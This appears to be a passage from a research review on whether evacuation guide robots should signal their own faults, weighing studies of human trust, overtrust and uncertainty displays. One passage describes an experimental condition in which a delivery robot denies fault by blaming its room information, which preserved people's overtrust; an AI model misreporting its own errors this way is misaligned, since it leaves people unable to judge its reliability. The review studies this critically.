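These figures are for directions, and the team did not test fault signals. Nobody had to act on what they saw. Smoke and fear would probably lower the figures, although the team suspected that the simulation made it harder to see which way a single arm was pointing.

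The tablet worked well only at close range. Every viewer near it reported that the screen showed them what to do. From a distance, nobody could make out an instruction, even when the screen showed a large red octagon, and most viewers did not realise that the robot had a screen. They described a red light they could not interpret. A guide robot that signalled doubt by turning a light from green to amber could have the same problem, since people at the far end of a corridor might see the colour but not know what it meant.

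Viewers understood "turn around" less often than any other instruction. Averaged over all the robots, they understood it 39.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.6 per cent for "go left". Yet an evacuee following a lost robot may need to be told to turn around. The two-armed robots did better with a gesture for staying put, alternately raising and crossing their arms. Most viewers took this to mean that they should not go that way, even if they missed that they were meant to wait. This wordless gesture was the closest the experiment came to a fault signal.

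Confused viewers tended to answer that they should follow the robot. This was one of the listed answers, but no robot ever gave that instruction. Some reasoned that because the robot had moved away and waited, it must want them to come. Critics worry that a robot's words will persuade people to follow it, but people might also follow because its warning is unclear.

Robinette and colleagues left out speech because alarms might drown it out. They did not test this assumption, but it is plausible, since the alarm in the staged fire of 2016 combined a buzzer with a recorded voice. Arm gestures also work for people who do not share the robot's language. But a gesture cannot easily explain that a map is out of date, and speech can reach someone who is looking elsewhere. Written messages can fail too, since many participants in the simulated office evacuations could not recall which one the robot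 had displayed, even with no smoke in the way.

### What people make of a robot that falters

A robot's movement could also reveal a fault, whether or not its designers intended this. *Movement Acts in Breakdown Situations* (Schulz, Soma and Holthaus, 2021) studied such a case by accident. In a house used for robot research, 38 people helped a wheeled robot collect cups. When the robot failed to calculate its path, it stood still and moved its head up and down. If it had found no route after 25 seconds, it turned a full circle to free itself, so the person could wait about 40 seconds in total. The paper's table records 62 problems in 760 short journeys, although the text gives 68, and 31 of the 38 people saw at least one.

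The robot did not speak, and nobody had told participants to expect a breakdown. In their written comments, they interpreted the same behaviour differently. One thought the robot had paused to check its surroundings thoroughly, and another felt it was being more careful and so doing the task more safely. Others thought it was confused, and one wrote that it seemed to have lost control. One woman liked its "little twirl" but also thought it looked confused.

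Among comments on all the journeys, including those without problems, Schulz and colleagues counted 15 that described the robot as checking or recognising something and 9 that described it as deciding or confused. The share of people who recognised a fault cannot be worked out from these counts, because people were asked only how the robot had handled the task, but some people clearly mistook a malfunction for diligence. An evacuee who made that mistake would trust a lost robot more after it faltered.

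The same ambiguity would affect a robot that went still because it had stopped guiding. Schulz and colleagues suggest making the movement's meaning clearer, for example by having the robot lower its head completely, as if in defeat, before it turns, but they did not test this.

Hesitation is easier to read when people know that it expresses confidence. Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, programmed a robot arm to hover over a box of pills and then carry it more slowly the less sure it was that the pills were sound. Before the main experiment, they showed videos of the arm to online raters and asked how confident it was. Nearly all of them recognised low confidence, but only about half recognised full confidence. Each version of the display had about ten raters, so the figures are rough.

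The raters had an advantage over the people tidying cups because the question told them that the robot was conveying confidence. An evacuee would have to guess that a slow robot was unsure, when it might instead be matching her pace or saving its battery.

### Deciding what the fault means

Someone who suspects a robot is faulty still has to decide whether to ignore its advice. *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) examined this decision in a home, with no emergency. In an online study, 176 people watched a video, filmed from the user's viewpoint, of a robot that managed a family's health. When the user came home, the robot announced that it was 4 pm, time to take some medication, but the user remembered the time as 5 pm. Participants imagined themselves as the user and chose what to do.

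In half the videos, the robot stated its information when the user questioned it. In the others, it was more transparent and gave a detailed explanation from its records, mentioning an iPad and the family's shared account. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was. In every version it stuck to 4 pm and never reported a fault or expressed doubt, so the study tests an explanation given by a robot on video.

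A total of 113 people chose the robot's time, 53 kept to the time they remembered, and 10 gave other answers. Of those who chose between the two times, 68.1 per cent followed the robot. Neither transparency nor sociability significantly affected the decision, but the explanation did change what people thought had gone wrong. The table lists the four most common reasons for the disagreement, the share of participants who thought each the most likely, and, in the last column, the share of those people who took the medication at the robot's time.

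| Most likely reason | Robot stated the time | Robot explained | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 50.00% | 21.59% | 87.30% |
| A problem with the robot | 20.45% | 19.32% | 45.71% |
| Someone else changed the information | 4.55% | 35.23% | 34.29% |
| A clock change | 12.50% | 5.68% | 62.50% |

The explanation shifted blame from the user to other members of the household. It did not make people more likely to suspect the robot, which a fault signal would have to do.

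The lack of a significant effect on decisions is only weak evidence that the explanation made no difference. The robot that gave no explanation persuaded 61 of its 88 viewers, and the one that explained itself persuaded 52 of 88. The difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 4. If people had acted on their suspicions at the rates in the last column, the change in blame would have reduced following by about 15 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

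Of the 35 people who blamed the robot, 16 still took the medication when it told them to. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues interpret this as overtrust, and suggest that people may find it easier to accept an instruction than to question it. A siren would do little to weaken that tendency. But people who blamed the robot were much more likely to ignore it than those who blamed the user's memory (19 of 35, compared with 8 of 63), which gives some support to the use of fault signals.

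However, participants' choices may have partly shaped their suspicion. They chose a time before giving their reasons, so some who had already sided with the robot may have looked for a reason that excused it. They also didn't know which time was right. A family member might have had a good reason to change the schedule, and taking a tablet an hour early may have seemed harmless. Following a suspect robot into smoke would be a more serious decision, but an evacuee would have less time to make it.

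The study also shows how a fault can seem irrelevant. Someone who thinks another person edited the schedule can distrust the entry without distrusting the machine. Similarly, an evacuee who hears "My camera has failed" may not know whether the robot needs its camera to find the exit. The robot can avoid this ambiguity by saying "I cannot tell whether this exit is open."

### Words and displays that express doubt

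People rely less on an AI system's answers when it expresses doubt. In an experiment by Kim and others, described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), phrases like "I'm not sure" lowered people's confidence and made them accept the answers less often. AI language models often don't express doubt, and *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) warns that people may then rely too much on wrong answers. Whether expressing doubt helps people get more answers right depends on whether the system does so when its answers are wrong.

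Poelitz and colleagues measured both reliance and accuracy in their own experiment, which used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model picks it out of 24 similar ones. The 210 participants, recruited online in the United Kingdom, played the person giving instructions. In most versions they could not see which piece the AI had placed, much as an evacuee cannot see what a guide robot's sensors detect. They read the AI's message, rated how likely it was to be right and said whether they would accept the move.

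Participants who read the AI's original messages accepted 78 per cent of the wrong moves and could not tell them from the right ones. Other participants read messages that also described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about some of the wrong moves. They accepted only 36 per cent of the wrong moves, and still accepted 74 per cent of the right ones. Reliance fell mainly for the wrong moves, so judgements became more accurate.

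The researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, had added these expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, like a fault detector that never raises a false alarm. In another version, the AI expressed doubt whenever its own measure of uncertainty passed a threshold. Participants thought the AI sounded about equally confident in both versions (58.5 and 56.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 85.7 when it expressed no doubt). But the AI's measure was poor at picking out errors, and participants made no better decisions with it. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt in the wrong places can do more harm than good.

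People clearly noticed the doubt in that last version and acted on it, so its heed rate would have looked impressive, but they were often wrong to act. As with the navigation detectors described earlier, the signal's value depended on how well it picked out the errors.

The precise description may help even without any expression of doubt. It lowered people's average rating of how likely the AI was to be right from 77.6 to 67.3 out of 100, although the AI sounded just as confident. Participants could compare the piece it named with the one they had asked for. A guide robot might let evacuees make a similar check by saying "I am taking you to the door beside the kitchen," because someone who had just seen flames in the kitchen would know to refuse. This would not help a hotel guest who did not know where the kitchen was.

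Knowing that a system is unsure helps people little if they have no better information. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and others in which people accepted a system's confident recommendations more often than its doubtful ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the system was unsure. Smoke that obscures a robot's view will often obscure an evacuee's too. An evacuee can do better than the robot only with another source of information, such as a lit exit sign or a memory of the way in.

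In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025) added guidance about an AI's capabilities to displays of its uncertainty. This significantly improved people's ability to rely on their own judgement when they should, and somewhat improved the joint performance of person and AI. Staff could receive similar guidance about a robot in a fire drill, but visitors would probably never see it.

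Whether the robot uses speech or a screen may also matter. *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of presenting uncertain data. Speech earned the most trust but sometimes led to risky decisions, while text and graphics worked best for rational choices. The study did not involve evacuations, but its findings are a reason for caution about having robots express uncertainty aloud. An evacuee who hears "I am not certain, but please come this way" might trust the voice and give too little weight to the uncertainty.

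### A physical robot that showed its confidence

Of these, Schömbs and colleagues' main experiment comes closest to the situation of a guide robot, because a physical machine showed its confidence to a person beside it. The 36 participants worked at a mock drug-factory packing station where some pills might be defective. The robot arm checked a box, showed how sure it was that the pills were not defective and put the box in a parcel. The participant then added a box known to be safe and decided whether to ship the parcel or send it for further tests.

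For half the participants, the arm signalled low confidence by hovering and moving slowly. For the others, a phone mounted on the arm displayed 100 small pill boxes, and the number lit up matched the robot's percentage confidence. Each participant handled three batches of ten parcels. The robot's confidence was mostly low in one batch, mostly high in another and always 100 per cent in the third.

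People relied on the robot according to the confidence it showed. On average they shipped 8.4 of the ten parcels when it always showed certainty, 7.2 in the high-confidence batch and 1.9 in the low-confidence batch. That last batch included two high-confidence parcels, so 1.9 is about what one would expect if people shipped only the parcels for which the robot showed high confidence. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the batches, so this is another case in which a questionnaire would have missed a large change in behaviour.

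The results for accuracy are harder to interpret, because participants never learned whether any pills were defective. Schömbs and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the person shipped a parcel only when the robot signalled 100 per cent certainty. In the batch where the robot signalled full certainty throughout, 12 of the 18 people who watched the arm's movement shipped all ten parcels, compared with 7 of the 18 who saw the phone display. Several people in the phone group found the constant certainty suspicious and thought the robot must be overconfident. A guide robot that always reported 100 per cent might make some evacuees similarly uneasy, even when it was right.

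Most participants who saw the display set a personal threshold, often between 90 and 95 per cent, because defective pills could hurt someone. In the evacuation game described earlier, following the robot is the better choice whenever it is at least 75 per cent likely to be right. Someone who demanded 95 per cent would abandon a robot that was 80 per cent sure and do slightly worse on average. People who watched the arm move remembered it as either confident or not, rather than thinking in thresholds, and they shipped more parcels overall, 7.0 out of ten against 4.7.

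One participant assumed that if the robot was really unsure, it would not have put the box in the parcel. An evacuee could likewise assume that a robot with serious doubts about a corridor would not keep walking down it. To avoid this, the robot would have to stop guiding when it gave the warning.

### With seconds to decide

These participants had advantages that an evacuee lacks. The people at the packing station watched a preview video and then made 30 decisions. Those judging the puzzle took about 24 minutes in all, and those watching the simulated robots could study each instruction for at least 15 seconds. Nobody was in danger. A signal that people must learn to read, such as a scale of hesitation or a percentage, will probably be much less effective for someone who sees it only once.

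Hesitation also slows the robot. At 16 per cent confidence, the arm spent about 14 seconds hovering over and carrying a box, compared with 5 seconds when it was certain. Nine extra seconds matter little in a factory, but an evacuee would spend them waiting behind the robot in a smoky corridor, and might not know why it had slowed.

Signals that people understood at first sight are better candidates. Text on a screen was clear to anyone close to the robot, and most viewers understood crossed arms to mean they should not go that way. A shepherding robot stays near its evacuees, so it could rely on text, while a robot posted at a junction would need arm gestures to signal to people further away. Neither signal shows where else to go, and "turn around" was the instruction that viewers understood least.

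In the staged fire, many participants focused so completely on the robot that they missed the exit sign. They would probably have noticed a fault signal, but might still have seen no alternative to following the robot. A robot that pointed to the marked door while reporting its fault could show them the way out. Neither the staged fire nor the simulated evacuations described above included a robot that did this.

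## Whether trust in a guide robot is harder to lower than to build

Evacuees who notice and understand a fault signal may still follow the robot if they trust it enough. Critics of warnings can argue that people trust a guide robot on almost no evidence and keep trusting it after obvious failures, so a warning during an evacuation comes too late to change their minds. If so, it would be better for a faulty robot to stop guiding. The case for warnings depends on trust falling about as easily as it rises.

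Research on automation often finds that trust falls quickly after an error and recovers slowly, the reverse of what the critics claim. In driving experiments by Desai and others, operators typically stopped using a robot's autonomous modes when it performed poorly. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015) reports that people in pilot studies generally accepted a robot's guidance but quickly rejected it after an unexpected action. Yet in the staged fire of 2016, all thirteen people whose robot had just driven in circles followed it.

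### Why one failure can outweigh one success

A person can lose trust faster than she gained it without being biased. Take again an evacuee who trusts robots as if she had seen one fail once in twenty trips. Another bad trip nearly doubles her estimate of the chance of bad guidance, from 5 to 9.5 per cent, but another good trip lowers it only to 4.8 per cent. If she has counted *a* good trips and *b* bad ones, then

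rise after a bad trip = a ÷ [(a + b)(a + b + 1)]

fall after a good trip = b ÷ [(a + b)(a + b + 1)]

A failure therefore moves her estimate *a* ÷ *b* times as far as a success does, which in her case is nineteen times. Someone who expects robots to fail half the time would move their estimate equally far after a failure or a success.

An evacuee changes her route only when her estimate of the chance that the robot will fail passes the break-even point, which is one in four in the evacuation game. If her estimate starts at 5 per cent, that would take six bad trips in a row. Until then she trusts the robot less after each failure but keeps following it. Her trust could therefore be easy to lower even if it is hard to stop her from following the robot.

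### How easily a robot wins followers

*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports a physical experiment larger than the staged fire. A smoke alarm went off without warning while people were taking part in what seemed to be an ordinary robot experiment. The team ran 112 people through several conditions, and 95.28 per cent followed the robot's guidance to a distant, less familiar exit. No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 of 106 does, so the team probably left six people out of the count.

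In one condition of the study reported in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), an experimenter introduced each participant to a two-armed robot, which led them to a cubicle to read a paper. Four minutes later an alarm sounded, and the robot turned and gestured towards the door. Participants could follow the robot to an unfamiliar exit or leave by the door they had come in by. Exit signs marked both. Of the 14 participants, 12 followed the robot.

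The robot had gained this following by guiding people correctly on one short trip. Evacuees tend to prefer the door they know, so most of these people would probably not have chosen the distant exit on their own. However, the overall figure may overstate how many people decided independently, because some participants evacuated in groups and may have followed one another. The published procedure also involves an alarm but no smoke, so participants who doubted the emergency had little to lose by following the robot.

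Some people accept a robot's guidance with no experience of it. In 2017, Robinette and colleagues offered people a robot guide for a virtual maze. When the prize was money, 85 per cent of 106 people accepted, and when they had to imagine escaping an emergency, 70 per cent of 129 did. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2013) had 12 people walk a small physical robot through mazes taped on tarpaulins, with directions shown on the robot's screen. There was no emergency, and ten of the 12 readily followed the robot's advice on the first run.

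### How one failure loses them

The 2017 virtual experiments also tested how a robot's failure affects whether people follow it. Participants recruited online went through two mazes that resembled office floors, choosing before each one whether to have the robot guide them. An efficient robot reached the exit within 30 seconds. A circuitous robot explored many wrong routes and took 90 seconds. A third robot drove to a corner at least 30 seconds from the exit and stopped, as a robot with wrong information might do.

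In the bonus experiment, people could earn a dollar, but the amount began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the survival experiment, they "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. The table covers the 90 people in each experiment who had accepted the robot in the first maze, 30 for each type of robot.

| Robot in the first maze | Bonus: chose it again | Bonus: said they trusted it | Survival: chose it again | Survival: said they trusted it |
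|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Circuitous | 21 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Stopped short of the exit | 21 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

When money was at stake, few people stopped following the robot after it failed, and the 13-point gap between the efficient robot and the other two could be chance (p = 0.172). When survival was at stake, about half the people who had seen the robot fail refused to follow it the second time. The paper's main text gives 30 of 60 and its breakdown of participants' comments gives 31, but the difference doesn't affect the result. Whether the robot had wandered or stopped made no significant difference in either experiment.

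Everyone in the analysis had already followed the robot once, so these figures could only stay level or fall, and they cannot show whether people began to follow it. Another 39 people in the survival experiment chose not to follow the robot at first, and Robinette and colleagues do not report whether any of them changed their minds.

The choice of failures may also make people look quicker to stop following the robot than they are. In pilot studies the robot sometimes circled an obstacle, searched everywhere except where the exit was, or kept driving into a wall. Participants took so long to realise that anything was wrong that the experiment would have run far too long, and some followed a searching robot for more than 15 minutes. The team therefore kept only failures that people recognised. An evacuee behind a robot with an old map may be like the pilot participants, who kept following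 because nothing indicated to them that the robot had failed.

Half the followers abandoned the robot after one failure, which also shows how little their first choice had committed them to it. Before the survival experiment, participants read that about half of people survived without a robot, so someone should refuse the robot only if she thinks it will fail more than half the time. The evacuee with twenty trips behind her would still be far from refusing after one more failure, but someone whose confidence was equivalent to having seen only one good trip and one bad one would refuse. Many people who accept an unfamiliar robot may have hardly any view of it, which would make their trust easy both to win and to lose.

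### Trust over repeated use

A guide robot in a hotel or an office might lead visitors to meeting rooms for months before its first fire, and trust in it could become hard to lower in that time. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) simulated four weeks of reliance on a robot that fed a cat. The 110 participants imagined being on safari and chose each day between an enjoyable jungle trip and a dull drive to a village to check that the robot had fed the cat. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10.

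| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 (failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Three good weeks raised trust by 2.8 points, mostly in the first week, and one week with three failures lowered it by 4.4. On this scale, trust was easier to lower than to build. For 58 per cent of participants, trust fell too late to prevent the death of their imaginary cat.

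The number of checks hardly rose in the last week, but this is weak evidence of another case of behaviour lagging behind trust. People learned whether the robot had fed the cat only on days when they checked, and the trip ended that same week, so they had little chance to act on what they learned. Since nobody's cat was really in danger, the experiment is a better guide to how trust builds than to how much risk people will accept.

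Ullrich and colleagues also tried to lower trust before the trip by showing half the participants a video of the robot botching a feeding. The other half saw it succeed. Average trust began at 3.5 in the first group and 6.5 in the second. After one week of good performance, it was 6.8 and 7.6. Bad customer reviews had a smaller effect, which disappeared by the end of the first week. The bad video did not significantly reduce the share of dead cats (52 per cent, against 64 per cent after the good one), although the sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

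This matters for fault signals that come before an emergency. A hotel guest might read at check-in that the robot guides badly in smoke, follow it to breakfast without trouble for a week, and have largely forgotten the warning by the time the alarm sounds. Ullrich and colleagues consider making a machine fail harmlessly at regular intervals, so that people's experience of it is never wholly good, but they recognise that this would annoy users and damage the maker's reputation. The staged fire is another reason to doubt the idea, since the harmless detour there stopped nobody from following the robot.

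Trust in a navigation robot can also recover quickly. Mason and colleagues gave each of their 12 participants one run with good directions, two with bad directions and a final run with good ones. Trust ratings fell during the bad runs and recovered in the last, though the fall was not statistically significant. By the end, most people said they trusted the robot more than before. The only lasting drop was at the top of the scale, where several people had rated their trust at 10 after the first run and nobody did after the last. In one of the two run orders, all but one participant followed the robot into a dead end straight after its good first run.

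### A model of gains and losses

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison of how often trust rises and falls. The study recruited 19 people online and analysed data from 16. In each of 60 rounds, participants chose whether to let a simulated hospital robot deliver medicine by itself or steer it by remote control. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time on its own. After each failure, an administrator reported the error and the robot displayed a message about it.

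The researchers treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and used people's choices to estimate the chance that each event would switch it. The estimates rose and fell with participants' own trust ratings, which is some evidence that the hidden state corresponds to what people mean by trust.

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
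| Failure, then a short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, then an apology and a promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, then a denial | 0.88 | 0 |

In this model, a success raises low trust 21 per cent of the time. A failure ends high trust 22 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 12 to 33 per cent across the four messages. These rates are nearly equal, which supports neither the critics nor the usual finding about automation.

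At least by the scoring rules, people in the high-trust state overtrusted the robot. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100 and a manual delivery earned 30. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time, so sending it earned 12.5 points on average, less than delivering by hand. Sending it would have scored higher only if it succeeded more than 87 per cent of the time. People in the high-trust state sent it on all the simple deliveries and 91 per cent of the complex ones. In the low-trust state, they still sent it about half the time.

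The denial did most to preserve this overtrust. In one version, the robot blamed the room information it had received. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault. Critics of robot speech have reason to fear the apology, but it preserved high trust least often of the four messages. The experiment had no silent failures, so it is unclear whether the apology kept trust higher than silence would have, as it seemed to in the simulated office evacuations. All four messages also concerned a delivery that was already over, and none told the participant not to rely on the robot next time.

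The estimates are uncertain because they rest on few failures. Sixteen participants made 60 choices each, for a total of 960 rounds. If the robot had made every delivery, about 240 would have failed, or about 60 for each message. Participants often delivered by hand, so there were fewer failures than that, and a few different choices could change the ranking of the messages.

### Ratings that fall while behaviour does not

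Failures may lower people's opinion of a robot without changing what they do, which would reconcile the staged fire with the usual finding about automation. The bonus experiment fits this explanation well. Only 24 of the 60 people with a failing robot said they had trusted it when choosing for the second maze, but 42 chose it. The reason they gave most often was curiosity (15 people). Others thought the robot was better than no help (nine), had not realised that it had performed badly (six) or expected it to improve (six).

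Robinette and colleagues collected these answers after the second maze, in which the failing robot failed again, so the second failure may have changed how people remembered their earlier beliefs. The distortion was probably small. Just after the robot failed in the first maze, well over 80 per cent still said they had trusted it when they chose it.

In the survival experiment, by contrast, trust and use fell together. Choosing the robot correlated strongly with reporting trust in it (0.745, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The threshold in the evacuation game could explain the difference. In the bonus experiment, people who distrusted the robot could still follow it because they risked losing only a dollar. With survival at stake, the same loss of trust was enough to change people's choices. But a real fire raises the stakes further, which should make people abandon a failing robot more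 readily. The gap between ratings and behaviour therefore cannot by itself explain why everyone followed the robot in the smoke.

### Smoke and screens

Perhaps people behave differently in a physical building than in a simulation. Chance is not a plausible explanation for all thirteen people in the staged fire following the robot. If half of those who had seen a failure would abandon the robot, as in the virtual survival experiment, all thirteen would follow it about once in 8,000 repetitions. Even if only 30 per cent would abandon it, all thirteen would follow about once in 100. The type of failure does not explain the difference either, because a similar detour led most people to abandon the robot in the simulated office of 2015.

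Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, repeat Wagner's caution about the visceral side of emergencies and add that people may freeze or blindly obey obviously wrong information. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that danger itself could increase overtrust, because a frightened person can hand responsibility to the robot. In the virtual experiments, however, fewer people accepted the robot when survival was at stake than when money was, and many explained that they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. But the two experiments also used different robots and instructions, and imagined danger may affect people differently than smoke does.

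Other features of the settings could matter more than fear. In the virtual mazes, the program asked people whether they wanted the robot, and they had read how well others did without it. Nobody asked people this in the staged fire, and it is easier to decline a robot when asked than to turn away from the only guidance one has noticed.

A robot's physical presence may also encourage people to follow it. Mason's participants were in no danger and could have solved the mazes themselves, but they disregarded only 38 of the robot's 514 directions. That count understates their independence, because the robot adapted its directions to the new position once someone strayed. Still, it suggests that people can keep following a fallible robot beside them even when they have no reason to be afraid.

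Curiosity also complicates the comparison between the on-screen survival experiment and the staged fire. On screen, 13 of the comments from the 31 people who went back to a failing robot gave curiosity as a reason, and it is hard to imagine anyone following a lost robot through smoke for that reason. Without those people, even fewer would have followed the robot on screen after a failure, and the gap between the two settings would be wider. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that the results conflict with those of the staged fire and say it is difficult to tell which setting better reflects how people would respond in a real emergency.

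### Distrusting one robot while trusting robots

People might also distrust a particular robot but still believe that such machines generally have accurate information about the exits. Most participants in the staged fire gave reasons of this kind for following the robot. One person in the bonus experiment trusted the programmers but not the robot. Such a belief would explain why so many people accept a robot they have never met, and why a wrong turn on the way to a meeting room does little to reduce their confidence in its map of the exits.

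The delivery experiment suggests that trust in one robot may carry over to the next. Each round introduced a robot with a different name, but a model that carried trust over between rounds still matched people's ratings. If one robot's failure lowers trust in the next, people are judging the whole fleet, and their belief in it is less likely to survive the failure of any single robot. But the carry-over was an assumption of the model, and the robots differed in little except their names.

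The virtual evacuations are more direct evidence against the general belief. Online participants presumably had similar ideas about what robots know, yet many stopped following the robot after one failure. A general belief could explain why people followed the robot in the staged fire only if it is stronger in a physical building, perhaps because people assume that whoever put an emergency robot there had tested it. Researchers could test whether trust in the particular robot matters by having one robot fail and a different one appear when the alarm sounds. If it does matter, more people should follow the second robot than the first, but the test can't show a difference if everyone already follows the robot that failed.

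### A narrower claim

The general claim that trust is harder to lower than to build has little support. Ullrich's participants lost more trust in one bad week than they had gained in three good ones, and in the delivery model gains and losses were about equally likely. Both studies measured rises and falls in trust on the same scale, but neither involved a guide robot or an emergency. None of the evacuation experiments described here made that comparison.

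The evidence does support the narrower claim that people will readily follow a guide robot in a physical building, and that a failure on an earlier trip with a different purpose may not stop them. The evidence about earlier failures comes only from the staged fire, which had thirteen people in the main comparison and a few more in exploratory conditions. When the task is on a screen, with a clear question and a known alternative, people easily stop following the robot.

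Fault signals could still work even if the narrower claim is true, because a signal about the present route can carry far more information than an earlier mistake. Suppose the evacuee who puts the chance of bad guidance at 5 per cent meets a robot that flags 80 per cent of its wrong routes and 5 per cent of its right ones. In 1,000 emergencies it would flag 40 of the 50 wrong routes and about 48 of the 950 right ones, so after one flag she should put the chance of bad guidance at about 46 per cent. That is past the one-in-four threshold, which she would otherwise reach only after six failed trips in a row. But she would have to believe the warnings are that accurate, and someone meeting the robot for the first time in a fire has no record to judge them by.
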